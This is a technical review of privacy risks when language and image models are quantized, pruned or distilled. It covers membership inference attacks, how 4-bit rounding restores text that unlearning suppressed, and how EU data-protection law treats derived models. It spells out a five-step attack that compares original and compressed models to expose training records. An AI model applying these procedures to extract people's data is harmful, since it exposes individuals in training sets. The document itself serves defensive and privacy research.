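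The very low figures at 1.58 bits should also be read with caution. When the team repeated the rounding 100 times on CIFAR-100 with BRECQ, the most accurate of their three methods, the models fell into two groups, one of which was more accurate and leaked much more. A developer who tested one such model therefore could not assume that the next would be as safe. On TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, AdaRound at 1.58 bits cut accuracy from 58% to 33%. Keeping the last layer at 8 bits recovered most of the lost accuracy, but leakage rose again.

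The measured risk also depends on the strength of the attack. LiRA has a simpler form that needs less computation and uses only shadow models trained without the record. On TinyImageNet at 2 bits, this form found almost nothing, while the full attack identified 10% to 13% of the training images at the same false-positive rate. Even the full attack's results may understate the risk. The paper describes quantizing the target model but doesn't mention quantizing the 64 shadow models. If those stayed at full precision, an attacker who quantized them the same way as the target would get a better match and might identify more training images.

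In *How Quantization Impacts Privacy Risk on LLMs for Code?*, Haque, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia, CodeGen and GPT-Neo models whose public training data includes code. They ran four attacks on 1,000 code samples from that data and 1,000 from outside it. They report that both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding significantly reduce privacy risk.

At 8 bits, the drop in membership inference success is significant only in the statistical sense. One attack's AUC on the smallest Pythia model fell from 0.6491 to 0.6480, and no Pythia result fell by more than about 0.2% of its value. A test that compares two versions of a model on the same records can detect a change this small, but the change makes no practical difference to anyone whose code is in the training data.

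At 4 bits, how much the AUC drops depends on the attack. The largest drop among the Pythia models was from 0.671 to 0.604, for an attack that compares the model's loss with that of a separate reference model. The strongest attack overall, which divides a measure of the model's loss by the compressed size of the text, lost only about 1.1% of its AUC on average. Quantizing the target model changes its losses but not the reference model's, so part of the larger drop may come from a mismatch that an attacker could remove by choosing a better reference model. Haque and colleagues don't report true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, so a few badly exposed samples could have gone unnoticed.

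They also recommend choosing a large model at 4 bits over a small one at full precision. Their example is a 410-million-parameter Pythia at 4 bits, which takes 42% less space than the full-precision 160-million-parameter model and writes code about equally well. Its AUC is 0.6740, against 0.6744 for the smaller model, so the larger model is a good choice for efficiency but offers about the same privacy.

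None of these attacks tests whether the model will output a record. Kapelinski and Kreutz found that a model's membership scores could stay high after 4-bit rounding while extraction fell to zero, so a steady AUC doesn't rule out a large fall in recitation.

### A theory that ranks quantizers

In *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, Aubinais, Formont and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare quantizers without depending on any particular attack. They measure security on a scale from 0, where some attack is almost always right, to 1, where no attack does better than guessing.

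The idea behind their theory is that a quantized model has a finite number of possible weight settings. Suppose training selects the setting with the lowest average loss on the private records. A single letter can then affect the released model only by changing which setting wins. That is unlikely if the best setting beats every rival clearly, and more likely if a rival is close behind and the letters differ a lot in which of the two they favour. The indicator combines these two quantities:

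r = ½ · min over rivals of (gap in average loss)² / (variance of the loss difference across records).

When the number of records n is large, the advantage of the best possible attack shrinks at least about as fast as e^(−n·r). If the deciding rival is worse by 0.1 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across records, r is 0.02. With 1,000 records, the advantage is at most about e^(−20), which is effectively zero. If the rival is worse by only 0.02 on average, r falls to 0.0008 and the advantage could be as high as about e^(−0.8), or 0.45, which would be a serious leak. Finer rounding creates more settings that lie close together, so it tends to give a smaller r and a less secure model.

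The proof assumes that training minimizes the average loss, that only a limited number of competing settings matter, and that the gap between the two best settings shrinks as the dataset grows, but more slowly than 1/√n. The result describes a trend for very large datasets and gives no guarantee for a particular model, so Aubinais and colleagues use r only to rank quantizers. Even a small network has too many possible settings to compute r exactly, so they estimate it from versions of the model saved during training.

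The ranking held up well in their tests. On small classifiers trained on artificial data, it had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with a direct estimate of security that required hundreds of trained models. In a setup close to the insurance firm's, they also fine-tuned 20 copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, each for ten passes over about 10,000 descriptions of molecules. They then rounded the models to between 1 and 8 bits with GPTQ and two other quantizers. The versions that the indicator ranked as least secure were the easiest to attack with LiRA.

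The same study found no quantizer that combined good privacy with good performance. In a set of models that predict the properties of molecules, rounding to 2 bits or more preserved performance but did not improve privacy. Rounding to 1.58 bits improved privacy but reduced the models' performance by about 10%.

### The original and a compressed version together

Developers often publish a model in several sizes to suit different hardware. *CompLeak* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who can query more than one of these versions may learn much more about the training data than an attacker who can query only one.

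Their attack relies on compression changing a model's answers more on training records than on other records. Suppose the insurance firm has a model that sorts letters by type of claim. The original model gives the correct type a probability of 97% both for a letter in its training data and for a letter outside it. The pruned version gives 85% for the training letter and 95% for the other. An attacker can't tell the letters apart from the original's answers alone, but can do so by comparing how far each probability fell, which is 12 percentage points for the training letter and 2 for the other.

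The attacker first needs data similar to the private data, and must know the design of the models and how the developer compressed them. The attack then has five steps:

1. Train a stand-in for the original model on half of the similar data, and compress it in the same way as the developer did.
2. Run every record through both stand-ins and save the probabilities that each gives to every class.
3. Sort the first model's probabilities from highest to lowest, put the second model's in the same order, and join the two lists.
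4. Train a classifier on the joined lists to separate the records that the stand-ins trained on from the rest.
5. Query the developer's two real models about a target record, and give the joined result to the classifier.

A simple threshold attack on an image model correctly judged whether an image was in the training data 56.7% of the time against the original model and 52.9% of the time against a version with 90% of its weights removed. Li and colleagues reached 79.9% accuracy with an attack that used both versions.

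That comparison exaggerates the gain because the threshold attack is weak. RMIA was right 66.9% of the time on the original alone, so the second model added 13 points, not 23. The gain is still large, and it is larger at a low false-positive rate. The table compares RMIA on a single version with the best attack that also uses the original. One of the compressed versions uses weight clustering, which sorts each layer's weights into groups and gives every weight in a group the same value.

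| Compressed version | Accuracy, this version alone | Accuracy, with the original | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, alone | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of weights pruned | 67.4% | 84.1% | 3.4% | 39.0% |
| 90% of weights pruned | 64.6% | 79.9% | 2.3% | 25.5% |
| 8 bits, quantization-aware training | 66.4% | 91.1% | 3.2% | 81.0% |
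| 16 weight groups per layer | 66.0% | 93.2% | 3.2% | 67.2% |

The 8-bit version alone leaks slightly less than the original, but an attacker with access to both can identify four in five training images at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

Li and colleagues checked whether any second model would have helped the attack as much. They trained more models of the same design with different settings and random seeds, and ran the joint attack on those. It was right at most 72.7% of the time, so most of the extra leakage came from how compression changes a model.

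Using the original model and eight compressed versions, the attack was right 98.8% of the time and identified 95.7% of the training images at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

The attack is much weaker without the original model. Using only the eight compressed versions, the attacker was right 71.4% of the time and identified 8.8% of the training images at the same false-positive rate. The paper compares this with an older attack, which reached 61.7% accuracy on a single compressed version. RMIA reached 67.4% on one, so the gain over RMIA is only about four points. An attacker with only the three clustered versions did no better than RMIA on one of them. A developer who keeps the original private therefore removes most of the additional risk, at least against this attack.

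The attack also depends on seeing the full list of probabilities. When Li and colleagues adapted RMIA to use two models, with only the probability of the correct class from each, it was right 67.1% of the time, hardly better than on the original model alone. A company can withhold the full list if it serves its models online, but not if it publishes the weights.

### Why the data processing inequality still holds

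If a compressed model is computed from the original alone, the data processing inequality implies that the two models together contain no more information about the training data than the original does. This seems hard to reconcile with an attack that performs much better when it also uses the compressed model.

Part of the answer is that the attacker in this experiment sees only the models' outputs. Someone with the original's weights could compress the model and compare the two versions without the developer's help. This attacker can't, so the second model's outputs reveal something about the weights that the first model's outputs did not. The inequality limits what the best possible attack could learn from the original's weights, while the 66.9% figure measures only what one attack learned from the original's outputs.

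The other part is retraining. Li and colleagues retrained the pruned and 8-bit versions on the private images, so the inequality doesn't apply to them. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a pruned model on only 10% of its training images. The joint attack was right 64.2% of the time on those images and 61.0% of the time on the rest.

If a firm has already published the full-precision model, adding a 4-bit version gives attackers nothing new, as long as the rounding used no private data. If the firm keeps the original private and publishes several rounded versions, each one narrows down the original's weights. In the earlier example of plain rounding, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.30 at 4 bits, so an attacker knows it was between 0.25 and 0.35. At 5 bits it becomes 0.35, so it was between 0.325 and 0.375. With both versions, the attacker knows the weight was between 0.325 and 0.35, a range half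 as wide as the 5-bit version gives alone. Publishing an 8-bit version as well would come close to publishing the original.

If the firm trained the original with differential privacy, a single ε covers all the rounded versions together, however many it publishes.

### Several models trained on one dataset

A firm may also train separate models on the same records, for example one to detect fraud, one to sort letters and one to estimate payouts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*. None of their models is a compressed copy of another.

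Access to another model provably never makes the best possible attack worse, since the attacker can always ignore that model. If the models' signals are independent given whether the record is a member, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose a record's result on each of three models is twice as likely for a member as for a non-member. Together, the results are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely for a member, so an attacker who started at even odds is now 89% sure that the record is a member.

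Real models make related errors, so the evidence overlaps. Huang and colleagues express the gain from k models as

α = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i w_j ρ_ij,

where w_i is how much model i leaks alone, ρ_ij is the correlation between the leaks of models i and j, and the lower sum covers every pair, including each model with itself. For three equally leaky models, α is 3 if the leaks are uncorrelated, 1.5 if the correlations are 0.5, and 1.07 if they are 0.9.

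The *CompLeak* results show that compressed copies add more to an attack than that formula would suggest, given how alike the copies behave. This is probably because the *CompLeak* attacker can also look at the difference between two models, while the formula seems to describe an attacker who pools similar evidence from each. How easy a record is affects both versions in much the same way, so taking the difference largely cancels that effect and leaves the change that compression made.

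In the experiments, three models trained on the same face photographs predicted age, gender and race. The best attack on a single model was right 73.4% of the time, and the joint attack was right 86.9% of the time. At a 1% false-positive rate, the joint attack raised the share of training photographs identified from 5.1% to 10.5%. In another set of face models, the attack's AUC rose steadily from 0.656 with three models to 0.782 with six.

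The team also fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the same blog posts. One copy learned to write out the author's gender, one the age and one the star sign. The best attack on a single copy was right 78.7% of the time, and the joint attack was right 86.4% of the time. The star-sign copy leaked the most, presumably because a person's writing reveals almost nothing about their star sign, so the model could learn the answers only by memorizing them.

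Differentially private training reduced the joint attack's AUC on face models from 0.879 to 0.550, even with so little noise that ε was 635. At that value the formal guarantee provides practically no protection, so the defense has been shown to work only against the attacks the team tried.

### How much applies to generative language models

Studies of membership inference on a single quantized model include tests on models that generate text. Haque and colleagues tested models on code from their original training data, and Aubinais and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples. Both found more leakage at higher precision, but neither study gives a reason to treat 4-bit quantization as a defence.

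The evidence on attacking several versions at once is more limited. Huang and colleagues used a generative model, but each copy wrote only a short label, and the copies were fine-tuned separately. The closest test in *CompLeak* used BERT and GPT-2, fine-tuned for 30 passes to sort sentences into five levels of sentiment. Attacking the original together with a copy that had whole layers pruned raised the best attack accuracy only slightly over attacking the original alone, from 83.7% to 85.6% on BERT and from 79.6% to 80.7% on GPT-2.

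Rounding BERT and GPT-2 to 8 bits without retraining gave the attacker no measurable help. The joint attack was right 78.8% of the time on BERT and 76.7% on GPT-2, worse than attacking the original models alone. The best possible attack cannot get worse with more information, so the drop reflects a weakness in this attack. The results still fit the view that retraining causes much of the extra leak. Li and colleagues recommend rounding without retraining as a simple precaution, and also suggest fine-tuning the compressed model on separate data from a similar source.

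Li and colleagues don't expect their attack to work on large generative models, because membership attacks on these models usually do little better than guessing and developers seldom retrain them after rounding. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its letters for several passes has less reason to be reassured, because Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues found that attacks on fine-tuned language models can be very accurate.

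A generative model also gives an attacker more to compare, because a language model with public weights returns a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary for every token, while a classifier returns only one list for each record. *CompLeak* doesn't test whether differences in these lists between versions would reveal which letters a firm had used. So a firm that retrains a compressed version on its letters and publishes it beside the original cannot rely on the weak results for large models.

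## Compressing a model after data has been unlearned

Machine unlearning edits a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records. Developers choose it because it takes much less compute than retraining the model without those records.

Suppose a customer asks the insurance firm to erase her letters. The firm unlearns them, checks that the 16-bit model no longer reproduces them, and ships a 4-bit version. In several experiments, compressing the model to 4 bits brought back most of the text that unlearning had suppressed.

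### How rounding can reverse the edit

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model to minimize

loss = forget loss + α · retain loss.

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted records, and the retain loss keeps it accurate on other text. Developers also use a low learning rate to avoid damaging the model, so the weights barely change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that a common benchmark sets the rate at 0.00001, a thirtieth of the peak rate used to train Llama 3 8B.

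In the earlier example of 4-bit rounding, with levels 0.10 apart, a weight that unlearning moves from 0.34 to 0.33 still rounds to 0.30, so rounding erases the edit. If this happens to most weights, the 4-bit unlearned model is almost identical to a 4-bit copy of the original, which still recites the records. At 8 bits, the levels are about 0.006 apart, so the old value rounds to 0.338 and the new one to 0.331, which preserves the edit.

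Zhang and colleagues tested this on MUSE, a benchmark in which a model must forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They used gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the unwanted text, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats that text as a bad answer to avoid. They ran each method alone and with each of two retain losses, one that continues training on other text and one that keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's (KL). The table shows how closely each model's continuations of the novels matched the real text before and after round-to-nearest quantization, on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 100.

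| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, KL | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Quantizing to 4 bits brought back most of the novels in three of the four unlearned models. Without a retain loss, both unlearning methods suppressed the text but left the full-precision model useless. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave scores within four points of those from round-to-nearest quantization.

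The retrained model did not rebound because it had no memorized text to recover. Rounding to the nearest level uses no data, so by the data processing inequality the 4-bit models cannot contain any information about the novels that the full-precision unlearned models lacked. The text was therefore still in the weights after unlearning, but the full-precision test failed to detect it.

Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned with a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the content they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The averages are similar, 23% and 86%, when calculated from the main results by combining scores for reciting the text and for answering questions about it. These percentages compare each unlearned model with the original at the same precision. The original recites less at 4 bits than at full precision, so on recitation alone the 4-bit unlearned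 models average 80% of the 4-bit original's score but 56% of the full-precision original's.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found the same failure with another unlearning method, SimNPO. Compressing the model to 4 bits raised its recitation score on the novels from 0 to 71.3.

### Why such small changes disappear

In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how far unlearning moves the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The average change was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change. With 4-bit quantization levels 0.268 apart, more than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning. That spacing exaggerates the problem because it comes from using a single scale for the whole model. Quantizers that use a separate scale for each row or block can have levels about 0.01 apart, which is still about 300 times the average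 change.

Small changes can survive rounding, however. If unlearning moves a million weights by 1/300 of a step each, about one in 300 will cross a rounding boundary and jump a full step. The average change is the same as before rounding, so with enough weights the edit should survive. Yuan and Yuan (2026) make this argument in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, and trace the loss of unlearning after quantization to the software that performs the unlearning.

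That software often stores weights during training in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values are spaced further apart for larger weights. Near 0.02 the gap between values is about 0.00012. A training step of 0.00001 is less than half of that, so the software rounds the weight back to its old value each time, and repeated steps never add up. Near 0.001 the gap is only 0.000008, so the same step takes effect. In the MUSE training code that Zhang and colleagues used, 83% of the weights never changed, the same share that Mishra and Mehreen found unchanged. Almost all the changes were in weights smaller than about 0.004. A 4-bit quantizer that rounds everything between −0.005 and 0.005 to zero erases all of those changes.

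To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the software rounds each weight after a training step. They used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, so that a step one tenth the size of the gap between adjacent values moves the weight across the whole gap one time in ten. They used NPO to make the model unlearn the news articles. With ordinary rounding, compressing the model to FP4, a 4-bit format, raised the recitation score from 0 to 30.2. With stochastic rounding, the score reached only 0.09.

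Both models had forgotten far more than a retrained model would, so the team also tried stopping training earlier. FP4 then raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and 2.1 with stochastic rounding. Part of this benefit came from the stochastic version having changed the weights more overall. In another experiment, raising the learning rate by 40% cut the rebound from 26.3 to 7.4 points, although nearly all the changes were still in the smallest weights. The size and location of the changes therefore both matter.

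The quantizer's settings matter too. In one training run, GPTQ with a separate scale for every 64 to 256 weights changed the recitation score by at most about two points. With one scale for each output channel, which makes the quantization steps wider, the score rose by ten points.

Pruning can undo unlearning in a similar way. In a 1-billion-parameter model, Yuan and Yuan confined unlearning to the smallest weights and then pruned the smallest 20%. The model's average probability of giving the forgotten answers rose by 39 percentage points, compared with less than one point when they confined unlearning to large or randomly chosen weights. *TRACE* (2026) reports that removing half the weights of an unlearned 7-billion-parameter model with Wanda lowered its perplexity on the forgotten text from 16.1 to 5.1. Pruning normally makes a model worse at predicting text, so such a large fall suggests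 that pruning reversed much of the unlearning.

### Attempts to make unlearning survive

Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, which uses a higher learning rate but updates only the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted text. Mishra and Mehreen instead add a penalty whenever the unlearned model's logits on that text differ from the original's by less than a set margin:

penalty = max(0, margin − |new logit − old logit|).

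In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) train a LoRA adapter at a high learning rate to unlearn the data, then merge it into the model's weights before rounding them. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) simulate 4-bit rounding during unlearning to make the model forget the data in its rounded form too.

The table shows the effect of each fix at 4 bits. The last row gives the percentage of correct answers about invented authors, and the other rows give the MUSE scores.

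| Fix | Unlearning method and text | Forgotten text: without → with fix | Retained knowledge: without → with fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | NPO, novels | 66.0 → 0.0 | 53.2 → 43.2 |
| Logit margin | Gradient ascent, news | 24.4 → 24.2 to 37.0 | 49.0 → 45.6 to 52.5 |
| LoRA | NPO, novels | 41.2 → 20.3 | 50.2 → 58.1 |
| Stochastic rounding | NPO, news | 30.2 → 0.09 | 45.6 → 33.6 |
| Simulated 4-bit rounding | Gradient ascent, invented authors | 26.2 → 4.4 | 54.0 → 4.7 |

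Mishra and Mehreen's results for the news articles contradict their conclusion that their penalty substantially reduces recovery. Of the ten settings they tried, only one scored below the version without the penalty, and by just 0.2 points. The original 4-bit model scored 36.2. The argument behind the penalty also relies on the assumption that large changes in logits require large changes in individual weights, but ordinary unlearning already changes the model's output drastically through tiny changes to many weights.

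The LoRA result is more useful, but it doesn't show that LoRA prevents the rebound, because in the experiments by Abitante and colleagues there was no rebound after ordinary unlearning either. The ordinarily unlearned model's recitation score on the novels fell from 54.6 to 41.2 at 4 bits, as a partly unlearned model's might under any damage. LoRA mainly helped the model forget more of the novels before rounding and keep more knowledge afterwards. It did worse on the news articles, where NPO's 4-bit score was 37.8 with LoRA and 23.9 without it.

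Khan and Sohel's fix destroys nearly all the knowledge it was meant to preserve. They also describe 8-bit rounding as harmless, but their 8-bit simulation probably broke the models. The 8-bit models scored zero on the questions they were meant to forget, even when the unlearning method had failed and the 16-bit and 4-bit versions still answered about 60% correctly.

SURE and stochastic rounding suppress the text much better, but they lower retained knowledge by 10 to 12 points. SURE can also have side effects that the table doesn't show. Combined with gradient ascent and retain training, it cut the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. Yuan and Yuan warn that stochastic rounding needs a newly tuned learning rate, because otherwise the model can forget too much.

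### Why rounding removes text in other cases

Kapelinski and Kreutz found that 4-bit rounding reduced recitation of records that a model had just learned in fine-tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the news articles, rounding lowered the original model's recitation score from 58.4 to 34.2, but raised the score of a model unlearned with NPO and retain training from 0.3 to 33.2. The two models then scored almost the same because rounding had erased most of the difference between them.

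The effect of rounding depends on how large the latest weight changes are relative to the rounding step. If the changes are much smaller than the step and mostly affect weights that round to zero, rounding returns the model to roughly its previous state. For an unlearned model, the previous state still contains the records. For a freshly fine-tuned model, it is the state before the model learned them, which may be why Kapelinski and Kreutz's merged LoRA models reproduced none of them at 4 bits.

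If the changes are at least as large as the rounding step, they survive with some error added, so unlearning tends to last. Kapelinski and Kreutz place their full fine-tuning runs in this category. Those models recited less because of the added error, not because rounding undid their training.

### Distilling the unlearned model

Further training can also undo unlearning. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model on general wiki information about Harry Potter made it reproduce text from the novels again. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that distilling an unlearned model into a new student model makes this kind of recovery much slower.

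They first showed that training a model to act as if it had never seen certain data is not enough to remove what it learned from that data. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs almost perfectly, and did the same with a student that started from random weights. When they fine-tuned all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the student learned it about as slowly as the oracle. Since the student and the formerly bilingual model had produced nearly the same outputs before fine-tuning, the difference came from what remained in the bilingual model's weights.

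Developers rarely have an oracle, so the team used ordinary unlearning to suppress Korean in one set of models and multiplication and division in another. They then used soft distillation to train a randomly initialized student of the same size from each suppressed model. When retrained on the removed material for up to 500 steps, the students regained the ability much more slowly than the unlearned models did. Some resisted retraining nearly as well as models that had never trained on that material.

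Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise.

A larger α removes more of the old weights but requires more distillation to repair the model. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. It required labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Lee and colleagues used it to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 2 2B. Resistance improved, but the average score on MMLU fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they distilled on too little text.

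All these experiments targeted capabilities, such as reading Korean, rather than memorized records. Lee and colleagues distinguish their goal from privacy unlearning, which tries to match a model trained without particular records. They also tested further training, not quantization. If a student starts from random weights, rounding can't return it to an earlier state that contained the records. It should therefore resist the rebound, as the retrained model did, but this remains a prediction. UNDO offers less assurance because it keeps part of the old weights.

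The teacher's outputs could also carry traces of the erased records. Behrens and Zdeborová showed that soft labels can transfer memorized answers to a student that never received them, although they didn't study unlearned teachers. Making the teacher forget more aggressively doesn't solve this, since *DUET* (2026) found that a student distilled from a model unlearned by gradient ascent forgot poorly and lost much of its general knowledge.

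### Honouring an erasure request before a 4-bit release

The insurance firm's safest option is to fine-tune again instead of unlearning. Because it fine-tuned an existing model on only 10,000 letters, it can return to that model, fine-tune it on the remaining letters and round the result. This takes far less compute than repeating the original training, and the retrained models in these experiments did not rebound at 4 bits.

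If retraining is too expensive, the firm should check how many weights the unlearning run changed. Yuan and Yuan recommend this check because a run can appear successful while most weights stay unchanged. One popular package stores weights at higher precision when it runs on several processors but uses plain bfloat16 on one, so the same unlearning recipe can pass a test on several processors and fail it on one.

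The firm then has to test the 4-bit model for both recitation and membership, which is whether an attacker can tell that an article was in the training data. In Yuan and Yuan's test of GPTQ with 256 weights per scale, recitation rose by only two points, but the membership score moved about halfway from the retrained model's level to the original's. Even a recitation score of zero doesn't prove that the unlearning worked, because heavily unlearned models predicted the erased articles so badly that an attacker could identify them almost perfectly.

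If the firm also publishes the full-precision weights, it cannot control which 4-bit version people use. Anyone can apply a different quantizer to the weights, without private data or further training, and may recover letters that the firm's own 4-bit version does not reproduce.

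## Data-protection claims about small derived models

Developers sometimes claim that a small derived model contains no personal data, that a request to erase someone's records applies only to the original large model, or that unlawful training of the large model does not affect the small one. In Europe, whether these claims hold depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information.

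### Whether a model can contain personal data

European regulators have disagreed about whether a language model can contain personal data. HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, concludes that it cannot. A model breaks the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone. Training adjusts how likely each token is to follow others, so the authority argues that the model holds general language patterns and generates every output anew. It contrasts this with the IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle numbers that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, each of which points to a particular person or to something they own. The Danish authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

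HmbBfDI accepts that attackers have made fine-tuned models reproduce training data, but doubts that this proves storage in the legal sense. Some matches could be coincidence. An attacker also needs expertise, and needs the original training data to confirm a match. Getting around a developer's safeguards might be illegal in Germany. These points matter because the Court disregards ways of identifying people that are illegal or take disproportionate effort.

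Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took the opposite view. The Irish regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous, and the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that it does not. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and information can relate to a person even in a format only a machine can read. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. Regulators have to decide case by case whether other models are anonymous.

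The evidence on memorization supports the EDPB. The fact that a model works with fragments can't settle the matter, because an ordinary text file also stores "Mia Müller" as a series of numbers that identify nobody on their own. The test is whether someone can recover the combination, and models can reproduce 50 tokens of a training passage exactly. Coincidence can explain a stock phrase but not a random nine-digit policy number. An attacker doesn't always need the training data to confirm a match, since a relative or former colleague may know enough about a record to recognise it.

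HmbBfDI's argument about effort is harder to dismiss, but it depends on facts that change. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) describes most known re-identification methods as increasingly accessible and cheap to run, and predicts that AI agents will make them cheaper still. The guidelines are a draft that was open for public comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

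Other regulators also accept that models can contain personal data. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) said in a press release that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. In guidance published in July 2025, the French regulator, CNIL, expects developers to analyse and document whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, usually by attacking it. CNIL also treats the model separately from the product built around it, so a product with strong safeguards may fall outside the GDPR even if the model inside it does not. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says in its AI guidance that some models contain personal data by design, because they keep some training examples, while others may reveal it under attack.

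### The test for an anonymous model

Under the EDPB's opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data by querying it, deliberately or not. Regulators should consider all the means reasonably likely to be used by the developer or anyone else, including people the developer never meant to have access.

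The likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the training data. In the earlier example, the insurance firm's student reproduces 87% fewer customer letters than its teacher but still reproduces 38 because the firm trained on them. If those letters identify their writers and an attacker could plausibly obtain them, the student is not anonymous.

Output filters can stop a chatbot from printing a memorized letter, but the EDPB notes that they may do nothing against someone who has the model itself. This matters for small models because developers often publish them for people to run on their own computers. The EDPB expects a publicly available model to withstand tougher tests than one that only employees can use.

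The opinion lists the evidence that regulators may examine:

- how the developer chose its sources and removed unnecessary personal data;
- whether it used training methods that limit memorization, such as differential privacy;
- reviews of the code and a theoretical analysis of the protections;
- tests for membership inference, recitation of training data, and attempts to reconstruct records from the model;
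- records of who ran each test, when, how and with what result.

None of these is conclusive, and passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the protections worked, it can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance, and then examine whether the developer broke other rules.

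The opinion also mentions the ratio of training data to model parameters, which is less useful for a distilled model. A student trained on a huge public corpus may have a reassuring ratio, but the ratio doesn't count the private records used to train its teacher. The student's small size doesn't prove much either, since even a small model has ample capacity to store the firm's letters.

The EDPB's draft guidelines give a more detailed test for anonymous data of any kind. The data should contain no unique record of one individual, no link to other data about the same individual, and no basis for a specific and meaningful inference about anyone. The inference condition matters most for language models, because they usually hold no separate records to isolate or link. A model could fail this condition if someone prompted it with known details about a person and obtained new ones.

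An inference about a person counts as meaningful only if it depends on that person's own data and could affect their rights or interests. Most customers with flooded kitchens claim for new flooring, so a model may correctly predict that a particular customer did. To check whether an inference depends on the person's data, the EDPB suggests removing their records from a copy of the data and testing whether the inference still works. For a distilled model, the comparison student needs a teacher that also trained without the customer's letters. If the original and comparison students predict the claim equally well, the prediction comes from the wider population.

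The guidelines also treat membership inference as a possible breach, because learning that someone was in a dataset can reveal something about them. HmbBfDI excluded these attacks from its analysis, reasoning that they show what a developer used for training, not what the model stores.

An attack can count even if it succeeds against only some people, but the attacker must be able to tell when it has succeeded. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of a large workforce and gets one right but can't tell which, and this breaks no rule. A student model with a membership-inference AUC of 0.58 might therefore pass if the attack is only slightly better than guessing for everyone, or fail if it shows with near certainty that a few people were in the training data. If the model fails, the developer may still be able to show that the inference does not identify anyone.

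The two EDPB documents and HmbBfDI's paper set no separate rule for distilled, quantized or pruned models. The EDPB opinion covers only models trained with personal data, but that may include a student trained on public text, because such text usually contains some personal data and a teacher's outputs can carry more. Even if the student were outside the opinion's scope, the GDPR would still apply to any personal data it contained, however that data got there.

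### Who has to be able to identify the person

The same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, as the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The EU's data protection supervisor found that the agency should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

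According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), coded data is not always personal data for everyone. If the coding prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the agency's duty to inform people depended on whether it could identify them when it collected their comments, and it could. The Court set aside a lower court's ruling in the agency's favour and sent the case back.

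The ruling strengthens the argument of a small model's developer, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the firm's student model reproduces "Claim 48213: burst pipe, £6,200" with no name or address. The firm can look up the claim, so the text is personal data for the firm. A research group without access to the firm's files might be unable to identify the customer, and for that group the student model could be anonymous.

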